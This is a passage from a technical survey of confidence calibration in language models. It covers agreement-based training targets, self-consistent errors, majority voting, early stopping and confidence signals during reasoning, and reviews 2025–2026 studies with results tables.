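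Only the relative sizes of the ratings matter. Halving all five would leave the target at 0.8, so a general tendency to rate everything too highly largely cancels out. If the ratings were all equal, the target would return to 0.6. But when every response gives the same answer, the target is 1 even if the model rated each response at 0.2, so the self-ratings have no effect in the cases where a warning would be most useful.

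The model then trains on single responses. Write $c_\theta(x, y)$ for the probability of "Yes" after response $y$ to question $x$. The loss is

$$\sum_{j} \text{SmoothL1}\bigl(c_\theta(x_j, y_j),\, \text{SSC}(y_j)\bigr) \;-\; 0.1 \sum_{i:\,\text{SSC}(y_i) > 0.75} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The first term uses smooth L1, a standard loss, to pull the self-rating toward the target. At its usual setting, smooth L1 equals half the squared error for gaps below 1. The second term trains the model to reproduce responses with high targets, which is meant to protect its reasoning. Huang and colleagues also balanced the training examples across the range of targets, much as CalibSFT does.

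The table shows some of their results. Object Counting and MathQA were not among the training datasets.

| Model | Test | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.137 → 0.038 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 77.4% → 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Object Counting | 0.279 → 0.097 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 60.7% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA | 0.126 → 0.086 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 44.2% → 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.874 → 0.169 | 0.69 → 0.82 | 89.4% → 88.7% |
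| Qwen2.5-7B | Object Counting | 0.724 → 0.058 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 72.4% → 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MathQA | 0.624 → 0.189 | 0.72 → 0.70 | 49.9% → 64.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.467 → 0.400 | 0.64 → 0.56 | 73.4% → 75.4% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Object Counting | 0.473 → 0.046 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 55.3% → 58.1% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | MathQA | 0.132 → 0.043 | 0.79 → 0.66 | 37.7% → 43.2% |

ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and test set in the study, sometimes only slightly. For Llama on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, it fell from 0.055 to 0.050. AUROC fell in five of the 18 combinations.

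Qwen's calibration gains are probably smaller than they look. On Object Counting, its ECE before training equalled its accuracy, as it would if the model rated its confidence near zero for every answer. On GSM8K, only 10.6% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can't explain an ECE of 0.874. The untrained model seems to have assigned almost no probability to "Yes", and part of the improvement may have come from learning to use the word.

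The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved on GSM8K and became worse at ranking its answers. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.25 of its remaining ECE of 0.40, so at least 0.15 must come from underconfidence. Unfamiliar questions can't explain the poor result, because GSM8K was one of the training datasets, and Huang and colleagues don't offer another explanation.

The method was tested without the soft score to see whether the self-ratings improve the target. Without it, Llama's ECE rose from 0.086 to 0.109 on MathQA and from 0.097 to 0.160 on Object Counting.

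### Stopping once an answer is good enough

Self-Calibration was meant to save computing time. A model that can rate its confidence in each response can generate responses one at a time and stop at the first that reaches a threshold, instead of always generating a fixed number. Easy questions then take one or two samples, and hard ones take more. Alternatively, the model can weight each response's vote by its confidence, as Damani and colleagues did with RLCR.

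Early stopping gave Llama 83.6% accuracy on MathQA with an average of 16 responses per question. Plain majority voting and Best-of-N, which generates a fixed number of responses and keeps the one with the highest score, both reached 81.0%. (These figures are much higher than the MathQA accuracies in the table above, even for single responses, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference.) Early stopping's advantage over Best-of-N is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives 84.0% for the best of 16 responses when they are scored by the trained model's own confidence.

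With only four responses on average, early stopping did worse than a plain majority vote in five of nine comparisons. For R1-Distill-1.5B on Object Counting, early stopping reached 56.0% accuracy and majority voting reached 63.6%. Early stopping needs a low confidence threshold to stay within a small budget, so it often accepts a poor first answer.

The paper's most striking result is that weighted voting let Llama reach 85.0% accuracy on MathQA with 94.2% fewer responses than plain voting needed.

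Little of the benefit came from calibration training. When Huang and colleagues used the untrained model's confidence scores instead, early stopping with 16 responses still reached 83.4% on MathQA. In eight of nine comparisons, the trained scores added 0.6 percentage points or less. The exception was R1-Distill-1.5B on Object Counting, where they added 6 points. The generally small gains make sense because the researchers set each threshold to use up a given budget, so the results depended on how well the scores ranked responses. Calibration would matter more to a user who wants to stop at 90% confidence and have about 90% of the accepted answers be right.

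### Correcting the scale with known answers

If agreement ranks answers well but doesn't match their accuracy, questions with known answers can be used to correct it. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B and measured how often the most common answer was right at each level of agreement. For example, if answers with 80% agreement were right 65% of the time, the target confidence would be about 65%. They then fine-tuned each model to write its most common answer with the target confidence for its level of agreement.

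Before training, stated confidence clustered around values such as 85%, 90% and 95%. Training reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on GSM8K from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed, as expected, because the model trained on its own answers whether or not they were right. The gains carried over to medical and legal questions but were smaller. They did not carry over reliably to a related task, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. Models trained on that task didn't reliably get better at stating their confidence as a number either, so neither kind of training seems to teach a general skill of self-assessment.

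*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) uses a similar method with answers grouped by meaning, and its models write a phrase such as "high confidence" after the answer. Both methods use the labels only to correct the average confidence at each level of agreement. If 85% of unanimous answers are right, every unanimous answer gets a target of 85%, including the wrong ones.

### A failed attempt on Gemma 3 4B

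Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state a confidence based on ten sampled answers. Cacioli registered the protocol and success criteria before collecting data, which is unusual in this field. Before this training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers, and its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.55.

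Despite the title, the targets measure how often the sampled answers are correct, not how often they agree. They range from 5% when none of the ten answers is correct to 95% when all ten are, so computing them requires known answers. If Gemma answers a question ten times with the same wrong name, agreement is perfect but the target is 5%. Cacioli's ten-sample score has an AUROC of 0.999 because it already uses the answer key, so label-free agreement could not be expected to do as well.

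The planned training set kept only questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. Of the 2,000 questions, Gemma had answered 963 correctly in all ten attempts and 729 in none. The filter removed all 729, and 87% of the 1,107 questions that remained had a target confidence of 95%. A model can do well on such data by writing "95%" every time, and Gemma nearly did. AUROC dropped to 0.51 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the protocol's criteria for stopping the project.

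In a follow-up outside the registered plan, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new TriviaQA questions rose to 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the entropy of the model's token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.50, so the improvement came from pairing each question with its own target.

The rescued model still wasn't well calibrated. It stated 5% confidence for about half of its answers and 95% for nearly all the rest. In the first group 22% of the answers were right, and in the second 77%, so both confidence levels were too extreme by about 17 or 18 percentage points. Most of the training targets were at the two ends, and ordinary fine-tuning, unlike ConfTuner's loss, doesn't teach a model to average them.

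Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. The false answers were probably not the cause, since accuracy fell just as far when the training set contained only questions the model usually got right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test the model hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but the gain is hard to interpret because the model's response format changed too. These results come from one model and one training run, and the successful half needs to be replicated.

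### Where agreement is a useful target

Self-Calibration is the version that needs no labels, so a trainer can apply it to any set of questions whose answers a program can compare. The sampling takes a lot of compute, with more than half a million responses in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, but it happens only once. After training, producing a confidence score takes about as much compute as generating ten extra tokens.

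Answer consistency is most informative when a model doesn't know the answer and guesses at random. DeepSeek-V3 gave conflicting guesses at Kalai's birthday, so a confidence target based on agreement would have been low, and setting it would not have required knowing the true date. Arithmetic slips often produce scattered answers too. Farquhar and colleagues found such errors common enough that semantic entropy beat their trained classifier even on the kind of question the classifier was trained on, and the classifier did worse on other kinds.

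More samples give a better estimate of what the model usually answers, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that they can leave a shared systematic error unchanged. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train on their own majority answers. It separates error caused by too few samples from error that occurs when the majority answer would be wrong however many samples were used. The researchers reduce the effects of the first kind, but note that the second generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

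## When models agree with themselves and are wrong

The agreement rate measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not how often they are right. Suppose that on question A the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2. On question B, it gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.8. With many samples, agreement is close to 0.4 on A and 0.8 on B, even though the model is right half as often on B.

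More samples don't help on question B. A single sample is right 20% of the time, a majority vote over 5 samples 6% of the time, and a vote over 15 samples 0.4% of the time. In general, if $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, the agreement rate $r$ approaches

$$r \to \max_a \pi(a)$$

as the number of samples grows. If the most common answer is right, this limit equals the model's success rate on the question. If it is wrong, the success rate can be at most $1 - r$. Using $r$ as the confidence in a wrong majority answer costs a Brier score of $r^2$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when every sample makes the same mistake.

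### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. They took a model's greedy answer to a short factual question and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same thing. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The low temperature probably raised that number, since some of these answers would vary at temperature 1.

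The table shows how well several methods separated Llama-3.1-8B's right answers on SciQ from each kind of error, measured by AUROC.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probes on Llama's and Qwen2.5-14B's activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |

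Semantic entropy did about as badly for the other models, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of zero and no right answer can have a lower one. P(True) and the probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because these methods don't use agreement. But the probe's 0.79 shows that Llama's activations carry some information about these errors that its sampled answers don't.

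The last row adds a probe on a second model, which reads the question and Llama's answer. This helps because different models often make different consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The second model can be small. When Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B's answers, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to about 0.84, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.88. But the probes have to be trained on answers already labeled right or wrong.

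### High agreement on hard science questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the largest test of agreement on harder questions. It audits 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. They sampled each question 50 times, using AIME maths problems and the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond. The table gives the GPQA results, with ECE calculated using the agreement rate as the confidence in the majority answer.

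| Model | Majority answer wrong, all questions | Share with agreement of 0.8 or more | Majority answer wrong at that agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.30 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

Counting just the high-agreement answers lowered gpt-4.1's error rate only from 52% to 48% (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). The smallest model had a slightly higher error rate on high-agreement answers, but it gave them less often. Agreement did carry some information, since it correlated positively with correctness in all eight combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

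The participants wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and a fixed prompt. Average agreement was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini, although both were right on 48% of the questions. Some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make the models look worse than they are.

Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and gpt-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though the confidence intervals overlap. The majority answer kept the same content across orders for only 35% of gpt-4.1-mini's questions and 56% of gpt-4.1's. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Trainers who want agreement to reflect content could shuffle the options before each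 sample, but this wouldn't remove a model's preference for the content of a wrong answer.

Newer models make fewer errors, but their errors are often consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. They measured consistency across altered versions of each question, such as paraphrases and translations, instead of across repeated samples. Of the 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8. But about 90% of all answers were that consistent, so this group would contain many of the errors even if consistency predicted correctness fairly well. The error rate was 5.8% among the consistent answers and 34% among the rest, so keeping only the consistent answers would cut the overall error rate by about a third.

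The two models also shared consistent errors about 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Ding found similar overlap between gpt-4.1 and three Claude models. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, compared with about 5 expected from their overall preferences for particular letters. The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found is compatible with this result because they counted every question on which one model made a self-consistent error, while Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. A second model can catch some of these errors, but its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

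### When voting lowers accuracy

If a model's most common answer is wrong, voting removes the chance of a lucky right answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, using 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

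Questions A and B show how both can be true. Voting lowers accuracy on B from 20% to nearly zero and, with enough samples, raises accuracy on A from 40% to nearly 100%. The losses on hard questions are small because accuracy on them was already low, while the gains can be large. The 56.6% counts every question where the vote is wrong but at least one sample is right, so it is close to the share of questions on which Qwen's vote was wrong, about 63%. It doesn't mean that voting does more harm than good overall.

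Agreement was a poor guide to which votes to trust:

| Agreement rate | Qwen2.5-7B, vote right | Llama-3-8B, vote right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and only 35 of its questions fell in the highest-agreement group, so its results show little except that agreement can be high when a model knows almost nothing. Qwen is the better test, and its accuracy rose at high agreement but stayed far below the agreement rate. Bahuguna also tried accepting the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. This used 37% fewer samples than always drawing 64, and Qwen's accuracy was practically the same, at 36.8%. Ding likewise found that stopping once the samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without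 raising the error rate. Agreement can therefore indicate when more sampling would be wasted, even if the answer is wrong.

### Why wrong answers agree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked whether a fixed preference for certain answers is enough to explain agreement on wrong answers. They divided the samples for each question into separate runs. To predict the agreement in one run, they estimated the probability of each answer from the other runs and simulated independent samples with those probabilities. They kept the simulated runs in which the majority was wrong and compared their average agreement with the average in real runs that went wrong. The main result is the ratio

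$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated wrong runs}}{\text{average agreement in real wrong runs}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a fixed set of answer probabilities explains all the agreement. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, independent samples will usually agree on it.

In experiments with five open models on GPQA and AIME, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten cases. This is expected, since separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. It supports the simple picture in questions A and B, in which more samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer. The method doesn't explain why the model's most common answer is wrong.

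For the gpt-4.1 models, the ratio was lower, at 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. These figures reuse Ding's data, so they aren't independent evidence about how often agreement fails. They also combine runs with different participants' prompts, and a model may prefer different wrong answers under different prompts. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between runs, the simulation more than accounted for the remaining agreement on AIME. The gap may therefore come from how the data were collected rather than from anything special about gpt-4.1.

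### Whether reasoning concentrates errors

Voting works best when wrong answers are scattered. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes them less scattered. Models with and without reasoning training usually differ in many other ways, so the main comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same parameters. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

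The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, it is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For five wrong samples with the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, the value is 6/20, or 0.3. The table shows the averages without and with reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a broad test with up to ten options per question, and AMC is a set of competition maths problems.

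| Test | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Qwen3-32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons. This could be because reasoning leaves fewer, and probably harder, questions wrong. Althoubi therefore looked only at questions where both modes had at least two wrong samples, and the effect remained in all nine comparisons with enough data. The tenth, Qwen3-32B on AMC, had only seven such questions, so its large increase means little.

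Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions with fewer than half the samples right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, which left fewer questions where a repeated wrong answer could win the vote. The remaining errors were more alike, but voting was no less useful overall. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

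Agreement ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. Both are high, which suggests that the poor results on GPQA don't apply to all tasks. Multiple-choice questions are harder for any confidence signal because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on GPQA were lucky guesses. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605 there, and Althoubi estimates that no signal taken from the model's own output could exceed 0.735.

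### How correctness-only training can narrow the answers

The Qwen3 comparison shows the effect of writing a reasoning trace, not of training with correctness rewards. But such training has its own reason to concentrate answers. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in some group. The answer X is right for 60% of them and Y for 40%. If the model answers X with probability $q$ and otherwise Y, its expected reward is

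$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Expected accuracy is highest at $q = 1$, so training on correctness alone pushes the model toward always answering X. A model that minimises the pretraining loss would instead answer X 60% of the time. Its majority answer would be X, with 60% agreement, and would be right for 60% of the questions. Training on correctness alone raises agreement to 100% and single-sample accuracy from 52% to 60%, but the majority answer is still right for only 60% of the questions. On the other 40%, the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

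GRPO also cannot directly correct such an error, because a question provides no training signal when every sampled answer earns the same reward. Training on other questions might still change the answer. In practice, limits on how far training can move the model from its starting point may also prevent its answers from fully agreeing.

The direct evidence for narrowing is weaker. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues, which found that models trained only for correctness vary less in how they continue their reasoning. That study used only reasoning that led to right answers, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers became more alike.

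### Agreement compared with other signals

Despite these failures, agreement is often better than the alternatives. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) compared agreement with token-level uncertainty in a single response, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities. They sampled 15 responses to each GPQA Diamond question from Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. They scored each method by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about the failure rate.

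Agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for single-response uncertainty, but it needed 15 responses instead of one. Combining the two raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma, 0.035 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.045 for the larger one, but the confidence interval for each gain includes zero.

Thoria and colleagues argue that the signals complement each other because a model that commits early to a wrong path will repeat its answer, while uncertainty within the response may still reveal the problem. If so, combining the signals should help most with models that commit early. Of the three models, only Gemma committed early on GPQA, and it gained the least from the combination. With so few errors, the differences between models may be noise, but the result doesn't support the explanation.

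Other attempts to combine signals have had mixed results:

- Ding averaged the rankings from agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. The average had almost the same correlation with correctness as agreement alone, 0.30 against 0.31. ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.13, but averaged ranks centre near 0.5 and the model was right about half the time, so much of this gain may come from the change of scale.
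- Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on MATH-500. Averaged over eight models, it did no better than agreement alone on four other benchmarks. Weighting votes by confidence didn't reliably beat a plain majority vote either, in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. These models had not been trained to state calibrated confidence, unlike the RLCR model that gained from weighted voting.

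Choosing between samples for the same question is harder than flagging unreliable questions. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option letter over the next best when it wrote its answer. Across all questions, the preference was strong in 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones. Within the same question, it showed no detectable difference between right and wrong samples. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically favoured their own letter by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Token probabilities usually have this problem when they are read after the reasoning has settled on an answer.

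### What training on agreement passes on

None of these studies trained a model to predict agreement, so we have to infer from the training target how such training would affect self-consistent errors. If the target for each sampled answer is its share of the samples, the average target for a question is $\sum_a \pi(a)^2$. This average is 0.28 on question A, where the model is right 40% of the time, and 0.68 on question B, where it is right 20% of the time. A model that learned the target perfectly would therefore be underconfident on A and badly overconfident on B.

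The model would remain overconfident even if it learned the target imperfectly. A model trained with squared error does best by predicting the average agreement among answers that look alike to it, so its average confidence equals the average agreement. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1's average agreement on GPQA was 0.89, and its majority answers were right 48% of the time. A model trained to predict that agreement would have an ECE of at least 0.41 on those answers, the difference between those two figures. Its confidence could rank right answers above wrong ones better than agreement does if some self-consistent errors occur on questions similar to those where its answers usually vary, but the training doesn't reward it for noticing a repeated mistake.

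Training could also remove the low confidence ratings that sometimes flag self-consistent errors. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, P(True) separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75, so models without calibration training sometimes rated the errors lower than right answers. Self-Calibration would push those ratings toward 1, and its training on high-agreement responses would make the errors more likely to recur.

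Correcting the scale with known answers, as Steyvers and colleagues did, would fix the average, but right and wrong answers with the same agreement would still get the same confidence target. Telling them apart requires information that agreement doesn't contain, such as grades for individual answers or the judgement of a model that makes different mistakes.

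## Why final-answer signals give weak control during reasoning

Most of the confidence signals discussed so far concern a finished answer or a question that the model hasn't started on. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between those two points, and the software running it could use confidence estimates made along the way to decide whether to stop and answer, retrieve a document, revise a step, ask the user for missing information, or abstain. Control, in this sense, means using confidence to make such decisions. Cai and colleagues similarly describe complex problem solving as a series of choices between committing, verifying, branching, rolling back and abstaining.

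Two papers from 2026 argue that confidence in the final answer has limited use for decisions made during reasoning. Whether they are right depends partly on what the confidence refers to, because an unfinished trace can be right or wrong in several ways.

### Four things a model could be confident about

A prefix is a reasoning trace cut off at some point before its end. At any prefix, one can ask four different questions:

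- Is the current step right?
- Would an answer be right if the model had to give it now?
- Will the model reach a right answer if it continues reasoning?
- Is the finished answer right?

Write $h_t$ for the prefix after $t$ steps and $Z$ for the mark of the finished answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The two questions about what would happen next then correspond to the probabilities

$$F_t = \Pr(\text{answer forced now is right} \mid h_t), \qquad V_t = \Pr(Z = 1 \mid h_t)$$

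Before any reasoning, $V_0$ is the model's success rate on the question. Finlay and colleagues used $V_0$ as the target for confidence stated at that point.

Two traces for 17 × 24 show how the four can differ. In both, the current step is "17 × 4 = 58", which should be 68. In the repaired trace, the model has correctly computed 17 × 20 = 340, and it later fixes the mistake. In the lucky trace, it has written 17 × 20 = 350, so its two mistakes cancel out.

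| | Repaired trace | Lucky trace |
|---|---|---|
| Current step | Wrong | Wrong |
| Answer forced now | 398, wrong | 408, right |
| Continued reasoning | Succeeds if the model finds the mistake | Succeeds unless the model fixes only one mistake |
| Finished answer | 408, right | 408, right |

Both final answers get the same score, but the best decision at this point differs between the traces. Stopping here would prevent the error in the repaired trace from being fixed, but it wouldn't harm the answer in the lucky one. Anyone who plans to reuse the reasoning would want the model to revise both traces.

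Revising requires information about individual steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on self-correction, the system locates the faulty step, cuts the trace back to just before it, and regenerates the rest. Deciding when to stop requires comparing $F_t$ and $V_t$. If a right answer is worth 1 and the remaining reasoning carries a penalty of $c$, the model should stop when $V_t - F_t$ is less than $c$. Retrieving a document or asking the user makes sense when $V_t$ is low because the model lacks a fact, but neither probability shows whether that is the reason.

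The difference between $F_t$ and $V_t$ can be large. *VERS* (2026) tested this on 387 questions by asking for the model's current answer at every paragraph break until four answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer gave 39.5% accuracy, while letting the model continue thinking gave about 53%. When the model stopped thinking but wrote its answer normally, accuracy was 49.4%. The accuracy of "answering now" depends heavily on how the answer is requested.

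*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) looked at the reverse case, in which a forced answer is already right. It sampled four new continuations from each of 379 such points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH problems. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 points, and two or more lost it at only 13. A right answer early in a trace is therefore good evidence that the model will succeed, while a wrong one is weaker evidence that it will fail, because further reasoning can still correct it.

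### The argument that final-answer training leaves the middle open

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, write that training methods based on answer consistency, verbalised confidence or probes mostly address the final answer. They conclude that these methods give limited control over how confidence changes during reasoning. The trainer's limited control also matters to anyone who wants to act on the confidence values, because a rule such as "stop at 90% confidence" depends on the accuracy of the intermediate values.

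Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, approach the problem from the user's side, arguing that a single score for a completed response can't identify the step that made it risky and arrives after the model has settled on an answer. Both papers propose signals during reasoning. Wang and colleagues reward a probe's confidence at intermediate points, and Guo and colleagues train the model to write an uncertainty marker.

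Final-answer training scores only the end of the response. For example, Guo and colleagues' reward for final confidence is algebraically the same as RLCR's, the mark minus the Brier loss. It contains no term for confidence at any earlier point.

As a result, very different intermediate confidence can earn the same reward. Suppose that a probe estimates the chance of eventual success at three points in each of two traces. In the falling trace the estimates are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and in the rising trace they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both traces end with a stated confidence of 0.6. If both answers are right, both responses earn

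$$1 - (0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.84$$

and if both are wrong, both earn −0.36. Yet a controller that retrieves a document whenever confidence drops below 0.5 would act at the third point of the falling trace and at the first point of the rising one. A controller that stops above 0.85 would end the falling trace immediately and never stop the rising one early.

A Brier score applied at all three points would distinguish the traces. If the answers are right, the average loss is 0.17 for the falling trace and 0.26 for the rising one. If the answers are wrong, the average loss is 0.57 for the falling trace and 0.26 for the rising one. The final reward does not favor either set of intermediate estimates.

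The remaining premise is that decisions during reasoning need a signal before the answer is fixed. This is true by definition for stopping early, but less clearly true for retrieval, because software can let the model finish, check its confidence, then retrieve a document and have it try again.

Agreement between finished answers, like a final confidence score, doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose a model solves a three-step problem in 60% of samples and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. In the 40% that fail, it might misread the question at step 1 and make no mistakes afterwards, or it might get the first two steps right and make a calculation error at step 3. The agreement rate is 0.6 in both cases, but preventing the misreading requires a document or clarification before step 1, while preventing the calculation error requires a calculator at step 3.

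### How final rewards can still affect the reasoning

Final rewards can still change the reasoning. GRPO updates the reasoning tokens too, so if traces that mention a doubt or check a calculation tend to get higher rewards, training makes them more common. Jang and colleagues saw more self-checking even after supervised training with the loss applied only to the confidence tokens.

Guo and colleagues measured how much their final-confidence training changed the model's next-token probabilities at each position. Reasoning tokens accounted for most of the total change because there are so many of them, but the typical reasoning token changed little. The largest change per token was at the digit that states the confidence. These results show that a final reward affects the reasoning, but not that it makes intermediate confidence more accurate.

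Final confidence also has a precise mathematical connection to the chance of eventual success. Let $q$ be the confidence that the model states at the end, and suppose it equals the true probability of being right given the whole trace. Averaging over all the ways the model might continue from a prefix then gives

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}[\,q \mid h_t\,]$$

If four continuations from a prefix end with confidence of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, their average of 0.6 estimates the chance of success from that prefix. A good final signal can therefore produce an intermediate one if the software generates enough continuations. But final confidence must also be right on average after that particular prefix. This is hard to achieve in practice, and a low ECE over a whole dataset doesn't guarantee it.

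The same reasoning gives $V_t = \mathbb{E}[\,V_{t+1} \mid h_t\,]$, so a correct forecast of success should not change on average from one step to the next, because any expected change should already be included in the current forecast. Final-answer training does not enforce this on a probe or on any confidence the model states partway through its reasoning.

### When a decision can wait for the answer

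Guo and colleagues' own retrieval experiment is the best evidence that late signals can be useful. They tested models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 500 questions from each of five factual datasets, including HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Each model first answered a question from memory and could then retrieve evidence once. If it did, it answered again.

| Retrieval trigger | Questions with retrieval | Exact-match accuracy |
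|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated after the answer | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| Uncertainty marker written during reasoning | 61.4% | 40.9% |

The late signal did slightly better with fewer retrievals. (The paper's separate figures for the five datasets imply 43.6% for the late signal, not 41.6%, so one of the paper's figures is probably a misprint.) However, the experiment could not test whether the marker's timing helps, because both models finished a first answer before any retrieval. The two models were also trained differently, so their accuracy may differ for reasons other than the trigger.

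If a model finishes a bad answer before retrieving evidence, it wastes few tokens on a short factual question but could waste thousands on a long mathematical solution. Retrieval would also come too late if the model had already acted on a mistaken step, for example by running a command.

### Sampling from an unfinished trace

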